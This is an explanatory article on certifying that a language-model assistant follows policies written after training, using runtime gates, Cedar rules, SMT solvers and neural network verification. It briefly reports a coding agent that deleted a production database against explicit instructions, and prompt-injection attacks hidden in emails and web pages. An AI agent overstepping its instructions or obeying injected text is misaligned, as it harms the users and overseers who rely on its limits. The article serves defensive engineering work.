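# Certifying that a trained model complies with a policy it was not trained on

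## What is certified, and against which rules

Certifying a trained model against a new policy means giving evidence that the model, or the software around it, follows rules written after the model's training ended. For example, a company might use a developer's general-purpose model as an assistant that reads calendars, sends email and transfers money. The company's rules about money, personal data and confidentiality keep changing as laws, contracts and management decisions change, and retraining the model for every amendment would cost too much and take too long. The company still wants to know, and may have to show a customer or a regulator, that the assistant follows the current rules.

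A *policy* is a written set of access or usage rules that the system must follow. The word needs defining because, as Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control*, security engineers use it for formal access rules, application developers for constraints on an agent's workflow, and reinforcement learning researchers for the trained model itself. A *rule* is one requirement of a policy, and it may contain several conditions. A *certificate* is a statement that a named system follows a named version of a policy, together with the supporting evidence and assumptions. It need not have legal force.

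### Why a later rule is not in the model

The model behind such an assistant is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing nodes. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that gives its strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The result is essentially one configuration of billions of weight values, according to Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?*. The network turns an input, such as a user's prompt, into an output, and the weights determine what that output contains, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains. One can write this as f_w(x), where x is the input and w the weights. Many products add some randomness when they pick words, so the same x may give different answers even though w stays the same.

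If the developer finished training the network in June, a rule that the company writes in November cannot have affected the weights. The network may have learned a similar rule, since plenty of training text discusses confidential salaries. But no training text contained this company's spending limit or its list of approved recipients. The company can therefore either change the weights w or put the new rule into the input x.

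When w changes, the existing evidence no longer covers the model. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that developers rarely, if ever, update an agent's weights after deployment, partly because each update calls for a fresh evaluation and safety cycle. According to *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a security review and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. Writing "a changed policy" into the weights by the usual methods produces a different model, which needs new evidence. Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution for compressed models, which store each weight as a coarse rounded value. They write new material only into the gap that rounding leaves, so the released file remains exactly recoverable. But they do not claim that the original validation carries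 over to the updated model, because the updated model computes a different function.

Putting the rule into the input x, usually by adding it to the standing instructions at the top of every conversation, leaves the weights unchanged and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. How often a model follows a rule given only as text varies a good deal. *Learning on the Job* reports that on a banking benchmark the best models completed only about 40 percent of tasks even with the relevant policy documents in the prompt, though a failed task there is not necessarily a broken rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tests rule-following more directly. It kept a model's weights frozen, edited the rules, and examined 30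 *flip pairs*, in which the same case requires opposite verdicts under two policies. The model chose correctly between "compliant" and "violating" under both versions in 21 of them. A model that ignored the edit would have scored zero, so the text of the rule clearly had an effect, but nine failures in 30 are still far too many for anyone to certify compliance.

### Access rules, usage rules and the company's five

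An access rule sets who may see or do what, while a usage rule sets for what purpose, how often and under what conditions. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) explains that security researchers came to want usage rules because traditional access control cannot restrict what happens to data after it grants access. The paper builds on an older model by Park and Sandhu, in which a decision about use can depend on three kinds of factor. Authorizations depend on attributes of the person or the data (only the person concerned gets full access to sensitive records). Obligations are things the user of the data must do (a marketing company that downloads customer data must delete them within ten days). Conditions concern the circumstances, such as time, place or purpose (scientific use only). The system keeps checking during use and can revoke access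 partway through.

For AI agents, the boundary between access and usage has blurred. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) includes the conditions of action in access control, because a user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it works. Nobody can therefore list in advance the individual requests to approve or deny.

The company with the assistant has both kinds of rule. Before deployment, it had the model *fine-tuned* (trained further on a specific set of data) on its own internal documents, which included salaries. Some months later, it adopted the following policy.

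1. Transfers to any one recipient total at most 5,000 dollars a day.
2. No personal data goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
3. After the user withdraws the assistant's access, the assistant sends nothing more.
4. The meeting times it offers may depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy.
5. Only the personnel department may learn employees' salaries from it.

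The transfer cap, the personal-data rule and the withdrawal rule adapt three policies for an email and payments assistant from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026). The calendar rule comes from the scheduling assistant used as the running example in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The salary rule is a plain access rule, and the personal-data rule is mostly one. The transfer cap limits the amount transferred, the withdrawal rule depends on a fact that can change during a task, and the calendar rule depends on purpose. A colleague who asks for a meeting needs to know when someone is free, but should not learn about that person's job interview on Tuesday morning.

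### What the certificate can be about

A certificate may cover the network alone. It then describes how the outputs of f_w relate to its inputs, and it remains valid in any product that uses exactly those weights. But the network only produces text requesting a transfer, and other software carries out the request. The network also doesn't have today's running total for a recipient unless that total is included in the input. A certificate for the network alone can therefore cover what text the network will output for given inputs, including transfer requests, but not whether the money leaves the account.

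More often the certified object is the network together with a *runtime gate*, a program outside the model that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. A system can comply with a rule that its model would break, as long as every action passes through the gate. The certificate therefore has to specify the boundary of the system it covers. If an engineer later gives the assistant a second connection to the bank that bypasses the gate, the certificate no longer describes the system in use, even if the model and the gate are unchanged.

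The third thing that can be certified is a single recorded action, such as a transfer of 1,200 dollars at 11:04. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that certain actions, such as approving an invoice, should go through only with a compact cryptographic proof that the action met a *specification*, a rule precise enough for a program to check. *Proof of Execution* (2026) binds more into the record: the authorization, the path by which the system enforced it, the lasting effect, and a history that shows any tampering. Such evidence can be very strong for one transfer, but an auditor can't learn anything from it about the next.

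A certificate for one action can also become outdated before anyone uses it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready, after which the applicant edits a required field. The successful check remains in the agent's context and is still true of the earlier draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the new one. In the company's case, a check at nine o'clock that found 1,500 dollars of the daily limit unspent does not justify the transfer at 11:04 if another payment to the same recipient went out at ten. So the certificate has to show both that its facts were checked and that they were current when the action took effect.

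### Proof, enforcement and statistical bounds

The evidence for a certificate can also support stronger or weaker claims, and most misunderstandings about certified AI come from mistaking one kind of claim for another.

*Formal verification* is proving by computation that a property holds for every input in a stated set X, meaning that f_w(x) has the property for all x in X. A *counterexample* is a concrete input or run that breaks the rule, and a proof establishes that X contains none, even among inputs that no tester would have thought to try. The proof establishes nothing about inputs outside X, so its usefulness depends on how large X is and whether real use stays within it. The checking method must also be *sound*, meaning that it never passes something that breaks the rule. Proofs can concern a gate as well as a network, and these proofs also depend on parts of the system they don't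 cover. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists what its formal proof leaves open, including whether a real identity service, the component that identifies who is making a request, works correctly.

Enforcement is the claim that no forbidden action takes effect, whatever the network proposes. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions in one run of the system. In Ray's definition, a gate is sound if, for every possible stream of proposals, the trace that takes effect stays within the policy. A gate that blocks everything meets that definition, so Ray also requires transparency, which means that the gate must never alter a run that would have kept the policy anyway. The enforcement claim is attractive because it needs no theory of the network and holds even if the network is badly trained or under the influence of a malicious email. But it holds only if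 the facts the gate takes on trust are correct, including the clock time used to compute the daily total.

A statistical bound is a weaker claim, that violations are rare on a stated distribution of cases. In Ray's version, the expected share of unsafe episodes is at most a chosen δ. This expectation averages over both the random choice of test cases used to set up the system and later episodes, so an unlucky choice can leave a particular installation with a share above δ. The bound also assumes that violations in the test sample are statistically interchangeable with those that occur in use, which fails once an attacker designs messages to get past the check. Even when that assumption holds, a δ of one percent is compatible with a hundred unsafe episodes a day in a system that runs 10,000 episodes daily.

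Ray therefore uses "certified" only for enforcement relative to trusted facts or for a risk bound under explicit assumptions. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) is stricter. It calls a condition "discharged" only if there is a mathematical proof, and "satisfied with stated evidence" if the condition rests on data, engineering judgment or the decision of someone with authority. A real certificate will usually combine both kinds of condition. For the transfer cap, it might contain a proof that the gate adds correctly, test results for the connection to the bank, and a signed decision about who may change the limit.

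### Why the five rules need different evidence

The transfer cap and the withdrawal rule are the easiest of the five. Each is a *safety property*, meaning that any violation is complete at a definite point in a single trace. For example, the cap is broken by the payment that takes a recipient's total from 4,800 to 5,300 dollars, and the withdrawal rule by the first message after the user has withdrawn access. An ordinary program can read the amounts, names and times needed to check both rules. Enforcement suits them better than a proof about the network, which would be harder to get and would still not cover the bank balance.

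A breach of the personal-data rule is just as definite, since it is complete when the email is sent, but it can be hard to recognise. Checking whether a recipient is on the approved list takes only a lookup, while deciding whether a message contains personal data requires judging what it means. "Our colleague on the third floor is back from surgery on Monday" contains no name or number, yet everyone in the building knows who it refers to. Ray assigns this decision to a judge that will sometimes be wrong, so a certificate for the rule has to include an error rate. The rule's two conditions therefore need different kinds of evidence.

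A violation of the calendar rule may not be visible in any single trace. Suppose Tuesday at ten is busy, and Tuesday at two and Wednesday at nine are free. The assistant offers Tuesday afternoon when the busy slot is a routine meeting, but Wednesday when it is a confidential interview and everything else is the same. Both offers are for free slots and neither mentions a reason, but the offer depends on the reason, so a colleague who notices the pattern can learn from it. *MNC* (2026) makes a similar point about scheduling between agents, where deleting words such as "medical" is not enough because the remaining pattern of times may reveal the reason. A rule like this is a *hyperproperty*, a rule about a set of traces, so checking it may require comparing several runs. An assistant that picks randomly among free slots could make the same two offers without using the reason, so checking such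 a system requires comparing frequencies over many runs.

The salary rule differs from the other four because the information it protects is in the model's weights, put there by fine-tuning before the rule existed. Calendars, recipient lists and account totals are outside the network, so software can control the assistant's access to them. For salaries, the evidence has to address what someone outside the personnel department could extract by asking, including through indirect questions such as who in a team earns the most or whether an offer of 70,000 dollars would be a raise for a given person. A permission check on the payroll database does not help, because the assistant can answer without opening it.

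## Turning the written policy into rules that can be checked

Before a program can check whether the assistant followed a rule, someone must rewrite the rule as a specification. They split each rule into separate conditions, decide which ones ordinary code can check and which need judgment, write the code-checkable conditions in a formal language, and analyse the formal rules for mistakes. A person with authority over the policy then approves the result. Software can help with every step, but formal tools can only compare formal statements with each other, so a misreading of the original sentence can go undetected through all the later checks.

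### Splitting the transfer cap and the personal-data rule

The transfer cap allows "at most 5,000 dollars a day" to any one recipient. A program can check whether an action is a transfer and, if so, whether the proposed amount plus what the recipient has already received that day exceeds 5,000 dollars. But someone must first decide what "a day" and "one recipient" mean. "A day" could mean a calendar day in the company's time zone or any period of 24 hours. Under the calendar reading, the assistant may send 5,000 dollars at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. "One recipient" could mean one bank account or one supplier, who may have several accounts. A programmer who receives only the policy sentence will choose a meaning for each term, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

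The personal-data rule combines a lookup (is the recipient on the approved list?) with a judgment (does the message contain personal data?). A message to an approved recipient complies with the rule whether or not it contains personal data, so the system needs a judge only for messages to other recipients, and the judge's errors can do harm only in those cases.

### Deciding which conditions code can settle

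A person can sort the conditions of five rules in an afternoon, but a bank may have to follow thousands of regulatory requirements that it did not write, and it would like a language model to sort them. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can. Four models from three labs (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled each condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation, and "judgment" otherwise. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, the deadline is decidable, but whether a conflict is "material" is a matter of judgment. The 832 conditions came from six collections: the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokers), the rules of a deployed credit agent, a synthetic set with known answers, and two standard benchmarks whose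 items are clearly decidable or clearly judgment. With four versions of the instructions and two kinds of rewording, the experiment produced about 22,000 labels.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of conditions on which two models agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the clear cases kappa was 0.92 to 0.99, but on the 231 conditions from regulatory text it was only 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o called 41 of those 231 conditions decidable, and Llama called 145 of them decidable.

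If a model sends simple arithmetic to a judge, the company only pays for an unnecessary model call, but if it sends a judgment to code, the code passes violations and nobody checks them again. One precaution is to trust the label "decidable" only when all four models give it. On regulatory text, all four gave it to 33 conditions and were right about 97 percent of them, though this found only about a fifth of the decidable conditions. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, all four gave it to 41 and were right about only 83 percent. That is a modest improvement on calling every condition decidable, which would have been right 67 percent of the time.

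Unanimity helps when the models make different mistakes, but on the agent's rules they made the same one. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on regulation, called 1 percent of the judgment conditions there decidable, but 71 percent of those in the agent's rules. Rhodes attributes this mistake to the rules' mention of database fields, which makes them look mechanical. For example, one rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. But the agent itself writes that field, so reading it shows only what the agent recorded about its own conduct.

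More detailed instructions led the models to agree on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed about, but their shared answer was correct in only 57.7 percent of these cases.

Rhodes therefore tests the check instead of the label. A model writes the check that a condition seems to require, as a set of named facts and a decision based on them. The condition counts as decidable only if the check passes an *intervention test*:

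- The check does more than hand the whole question back as a single fact.
- It reads fields that the agent cannot write.
- Changing one of the facts can change the result.
- Rewording the record in neutral ways leaves the result the same.

On the agent's rules, with 36 synthetic action records, this test admitted 20 conditions, 17 of them correctly. It rejected five of the seven wrong labels that unanimity had let through. But three errors in 20 are too many for a certificate. A check can also pass while covering only part of its condition, as happened when one check covered only one of an obligation's three clauses.

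These numbers may not hold for models in use at the end of 2026, because the models tested are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Sonnet's provider has since retired the version tested. Rhodes later added a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did worse than the others, calling 92 percent of the judgment conditions in the agent's rules decidable. But it was a small open model with 14 billion parameters, so we can't infer from this result how a current frontier model would do.

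The correct answers are also uncertain. A model assigned them for the regulatory text, and Rhodes inferred them for the agent's rules from how the rule set graded each rule. For 53 FINRA rules, though, one person did the sorting without seeing the models' labels. The models again agreed little on these (0.34 to 0.48), although this time all four tended to choose "judgment". The finding that the models disagree is fairly solid because it doesn't depend on the correct answers, but the figures of 97 and 83 percent do.

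A company with five rules should have a person do the sorting and ask where the facts for each condition come from. Here is the result for the two example rules.

| Condition | Who settles it | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The action is a transfer | Code | The tool that the assistant calls |
| Today's total plus this amount is at most 5,000 dollars | Code | The bank's ledger and the proposed transfer |
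| The recipient is on the approved list | Code | A list that the assistant cannot edit |
| The message contains personal data | Judgment | A person or a second model |

The amount can safely come from the assistant's request, as long as the bank pays exactly that amount. The running total must come from another source, because an assistant that miscounts or is manipulated by a malicious email could report zero.

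### Writing the conditions in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids requests, and a request has four parts: the *principal* (who acts), the *action*, the *resource* (what the action concerns) and the *context* (any other facts). A *schema* lists the fields that rules may use and their types. With the recipient as the resource and amounts in whole dollars, the two rules might look like this:

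```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource
) when {
  context.paidToday + context.amount <= 5000
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
) when {
  resource in Group::"ApprovedRecipients" ||
  !context.hasPersonalData
};
```

The symbol `||` means "or" and `!` means "not", so the second rule permits an email if the recipient is approved or the message contains no personal data. The person or second model in the last row of the table must check the message for personal data and fill in `hasPersonalData`, because Cedar only reads that value.

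Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. A limit can be written as either kind of rule, but each has a weakness that someone has to check for. Under the definition in *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a rule matches only if its condition evaluates to true, and a missing field produces an error instead, so a forbid rule with an error blocks nothing. If the ledger is down and `paidToday` is missing, the permit rule above stops the transfer, but a forbid rule for totals over 5,000 would let it through if another rule permitted transfers. The forbid rule would still apply if a colleague later added a careless second permit rule for transfers, whereas a limit in the first permit rule could then be bypassed, because one matching permit is enough.

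Cedar also stores nothing between requests, so each request has to include the day's total as a field. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS has released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions.

The company could write the same rules in a general-purpose language such as Python, which can express much more. Cedar deliberately leaves out loops and stored state. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that this keeps evaluation fast and lets software analyse the rules mathematically. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives a similar reason for adopting Cedar in NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox: comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an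 answer. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced formal verification for another language, its Common Expression Language, partly because an AI agent can write a policy that passes every existing test and still fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

### Translating prose automatically

Writing two rules by hand is easy, but some policies contain hundreds. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates prose into Cedar. A program first derives the schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. A language model, the *generator*, then drafts rules from the agent's instructions and the policy documents. The *hard critic*, which is ordinary software, checks the draft for syntax errors, fields that don't exist in the schema, contradictions, and rules that have no effect. The *soft critic*, which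 is a language model, compares the meaning of the draft with the prose. The generator then uses both critics' objections to redraft the rules.

The test case was a synthetic policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written protections for 23 of the rules by hand. With those protections in place, the generated Cedar rules still blocked 42 of 49 runs in which someone had tried to manipulate the agent. In the other seven, the agent never tried to change a record. On ordinary tasks with the same protections, the generated rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. A policy that forbade all writing would have blocked all 86. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate work remained possible, so their block rates can't show whether the translation was right.

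AgentCore Policy, a commercial AWS service that became generally available in March 2026, already works in a similar way. It converts natural-language rules to Cedar (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It validates each draft against a schema, then checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

None of these formal checks show whether a rule does what its author intended. Suppose the generator translates the transfer cap as `context.amount <= 5000`. The syntax is correct, the field exists, and the rule allows some transfers and blocks others, so it passes. But it limits each transfer separately, so the assistant could send the same recipient 4,000 dollars ten times a day. The soft critic might catch the error, but it is another model reading the same sentence and may make the same mistake.

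Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, address this by settling what the rules must mean before a model writes them. Their system breaks the prose into small requirements, and a model expresses each one as a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. Software then combines the approved conditions into a *floor*, the requests that the final policy must allow, and a *ceiling*, the most that it may allow. If L is the set of requests in the floor, U the set in the ceiling and P the set that the finished policy permits, the policy passes when

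L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

If the prose lists every permitted case, the floor L and the ceiling U are the same, and the policy must permit exactly those cases. Otherwise, it may permit or deny any request between L and U. When a draft fails, the system gives the model a request that the draft got wrong and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rule. For the mistranslated cap, it might return a transfer of 500 dollars to someone who has already received 4,800 that day, with the instruction to tighten. The model can't change L or U.

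Vatsa and colleagues compared the results with 200 reference policies, which a separate program had compiled from structured specifications. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89 percent). When the same model wrote the policy directly, it matched the reference in 132 cases (66 percent). The gap was wider on 316 requests drawn from three real sets of requirements, where both methods also had to write the schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly, while direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly.

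Of the 200 runs, 22 failed. Three never finished, and the other 19 produced policies that satisfied their floor and ceiling, but the approved target was itself wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor included requests that the reference policy denied, so the finished policy allowed access that it should have refused. The solver worked correctly in all 19, and the misreading happened before it ran. It is still unknown whether a human reviewer would catch more of these errors, because Vatsa and colleagues' study with 14 people compared finished policies and did not evaluate human approval of the small requirements.

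The vocabulary used to write the rules can misrepresent the policy. In AutoCedar's running example, a musician lets her band download a new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule will let members of any band download the album, and no later check can detect the error. The transfer cap has a similar problem, because nobody can write the correct rule unless the schema includes a field for the day's total.

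### Checking the rules with a solver

The checks for contradictions and for rules without effect use an *SMT solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true (the formula is satisfiable, or SAT) or proves that none exist (it is unsatisfiable, or UNSAT). Cedar's tools translate a set of rules into a formula about every request that the schema allows, so the checks cover far more requests than any list of test cases could.

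A permit rule that can never apply has a condition that is UNSAT. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". Contradictions between rules are harder to see. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for Gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they make the permission useless. If p(r) means that request r matches the permit rule and f(r) that it matches a forbid rule, the solver looks for a request with

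p(r) ∧ ¬f(r),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". UNSAT means that the permit rule has no effect. The toolkit that AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents also finds permit rules that another permit rule already covers, and kinds of action for which the policy denies every request.

The translation into formulas could contain bugs, and a buggy analysis might approve a faulty policy. Torlak addresses this with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs cover five analyses, which check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy allows everything another allows, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies allow no request in common. If the solver works correctly, these analyses miss no violation and every counterexample they report is real. On eight published example applications, the median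 query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight.

The same method answers the question that matters most when a policy changes: does the new version permit anything that the old one forbade? The solver looks for a request r such that

New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r).

Suppose management wants smaller individual payments, and an engineer changes the condition of the transfer rule to `context.paidToday <= 5000 && context.amount <= 1000`, where `&&` means "and". The edit adds a limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer, so it looks stricter. Let s be the amount already paid today and a the proposed amount. The query becomes

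(s ≤ 5000 ∧ a ≤ 1000) ∧ ¬(s + a ≤ 5000),

and it is satisfiable, for example with s = 4,800 and a = 500. The old rule would have blocked that transfer, because it brings the total to 5,300 dollars, and the new one allows it. The engineer had kept the number 5,000 but stopped adding the new payment to it. With the condition s + a ≤ 5000 ∧ a ≤ 1000, the query is UNSAT and the new rule permits nothing extra.

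Running the query in the other direction shows what the change takes away. The engineer's version blocks a first payment of 2,000 dollars, which the old rule allowed. Cedar Analysis would call the two versions "incomparable" because each allows something the other forbids. Its other results are "equivalent", "more permissive" and "less permissive". In an AWS demonstration, splitting one rule for a photo-sharing site into three more readable ones made the policy less permissive, because owners could no longer see their own private photos. Such comparisons are useful for more than occasional amendments. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies formal methods to the permission changes of long-running agents.

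A comparison covers only what the formal rules contain. If the company replaces the model that fills in `hasPersonalData` with a worse one, the Cedar text stays the same and the solver still reports "equivalent", even though more personal data now leaves the company. An equivalent new version also keeps any errors that were in the old one.

### Deploying an update only when every query passes

A company can protect itself against inherited mistakes by also comparing each new version with a fixed list of requirements. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, make this a condition of deployment. Their system describes each proposed action by a record with a limited number of possible values, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A language model proposes changes to the rules, using tool specifications, runs of ordinary tasks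 and attacks that got through. For every security requirement A, the solver Z3 then looks for a record r and a verdict v (allow or deny) such that

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

In words, r is a possible record to which the proposed policy P gives a verdict v that violates the requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the proposal goes back for revision. ActGov deploys an update only when every query returns UNSAT, and administrators also have to confirm the rules.

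The company's list might require that no permitted transfer bring a recipient's daily total above 5,000 dollars. The engineer's mistaken edit would then fail, as would a careless second permit rule for transfers. If management raises the cap to 8,000 dollars, the correct new rule will also fail until someone changes the requirement. This is inconvenient but useful, because changing the requirement is a policy decision that the model or engineer who drafts the rules should not be able to make.

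Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against attacks that hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of runs with any of four models, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without protection. The effect on ordinary tasks varied. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share completed when there was no attack fell from 77 to 60 percent. When the researchers applied rules developed on another benchmark to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 percent of its ordinary tasks.

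A policy can thus pass every query and still be nearly useless, because security requirements only limit what it may allow. The company should also list what the policy must allow, as AutoCedar does with its floors. One entry could be a first transfer of 2,000 dollars to a new recipient, which the engineer's edit would have blocked.

ActGov's proof also covers only the rules and the stated requirements. A language model fills in some of the values in each record, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets a value wrong, the rules will be applied correctly to an inaccurate record.

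The person who approves an update therefore needs more than the Cedar text. They should also see how the sentence's open questions were answered (such as when a day begins), where each fact comes from, and which requests the update would newly allow or block. A 500-dollar transfer that becomes possible is much easier to judge than a line of code. AutoCedar records which sentence led to which condition, so if the company later decides that "a day" means any 24 hours, the reviewer only has to look again at the conditions that depend on that phrase. The solver then rechecks the whole policy.

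## Proving a new rule about the network itself

A *neural network verifier* tries to prove that a trained network never breaks a given rule, whereas the solver checks described so far compare formal rules with one another. The rule can be written after the network was trained, because the verifier treats the weights as fixed numbers and works out what outputs they can produce. This works well for small networks with numerical inputs. For language models like the one in the company's assistant, researchers can so far prove only narrow claims about parts of a model or short stretches of text.

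### A rule as a query on fixed weights

For a verifier, a rule consists of a set X of inputs and a condition ψ that the output must satisfy. The claim to prove is

for all x in X, ψ(f_w(x)).

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers search for a violation of the rule, an x in X for which ψ(f_w(x)) is false. As in the Cedar checks, UNSAT means that the rule holds, and SAT comes with a counterexample.

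The network and the rule are in separate files, usually an ONNX file for the network and a VNN-LIB file for the limits on its inputs and outputs. After an amendment, the company edits the rule file and reruns the verifier on the same network. Its proofs of other rules stay valid because the weights haven't changed.

Researchers have worked this way for years with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, use ten rules for these networks, four of which apply to all 45. They also report a new version of VNN-LIB that can describe several runs of one network in a single rule. A rule like the one about calendars needs this because it compares runs that differ only in the reason for a busy slot.

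### A worked proof

Suppose a small network decides whether an employee may open a confidential file. Its inputs are the employee's clearance c and the strength s of the request, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(c + s − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(c − s)
y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.6

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network grants access when y is above 0. After training, management adopts a new rule that the network must never grant access when c is at most 0.5. So X contains every pair with c between 0 and 0.5 and s between 0 and 1, and the condition is y ≤ 0.

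The cheapest method, *interval bounds*, computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the highest possible values are

W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. In the example, c + s − 1 lies between −1 and 0.5, and so does c − s. Each hidden neuron is therefore at most 0.5, and y is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. Since 0.4 is above 0, this proves nothing. It isn't a counterexample either, because h₁ reaches 0.5 only when s is 1 and h₂ only when s is 0, and no request has both strengths at once. Interval bounds lose track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same s.

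*Linear bounds* keep track of it. The best-known method, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z can lie anywhere from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 0.5, this gives h₁ ≤ (c + s)/3 and h₂ ≤ (c − s + 1)/3. Adding these cancels s, so y ≤ (2c + 1)/3 − 0.6. The bound is largest at c = 0.5, where it is 1/15, or about 0.07. That is much closer to the truth than 0.4, but still above 0.

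*Branch-and-bound* divides X into parts and computes new bounds for each. Here it is enough to split s at 0.5 and use plain intervals.

| Part of X | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| s from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| s from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

For weak requests, c + s − 1 is never positive, and for strong ones, c − s is never positive, so each part has one neuron that is always off. The bound is below 0 in both parts, which together cover X, so the rule is proved for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. If the bound had been inconclusive in one part, the verifier would have split that part again.

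Management then raises the limit, so the network must never grant access when c is at most 0.7. The weights stay the same and one number in the rule file changes. The verifier finds a counterexample at c = 0.7 and s = 1, where h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.1. The network grants access there, so the new rule is false. At a clearance of 0.7, the network grants every request with a strength below 0.1 or above 0.9 and refuses everything in between, so a tester who tried only strengths from 0.2 to 0.8 would have missed the violation.

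### Why exact answers can take so long

Interval and linear bounds are sound, but they may not give an answer. A *complete* method always proves or disproves the rule, given enough time. Branch-and-bound becomes complete when it splits on the neurons, treating each undecided ReLU as on and then as off. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could give about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a verifier needs good bounds to rule out most of them early.

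No known method avoids this growth on every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite the proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "a or b or not d". To turn it into a network, give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, add the neuron

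ReLU(d − a − b),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Then ask the verifier to prove that no valid input sets all the clause neurons to 0. Any counterexample is a solution to the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

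This result concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are far from it. Memory is often the more immediate limit, because the usual software keeps all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two processors. When they split only the storage of the weights, the bounds stayed identical and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. Splitting the computation as well halved the memory but loosened the bounds, which in a six-layer network were off by hundreds of units and therefore useless.

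### Adding a gate or changing the weights

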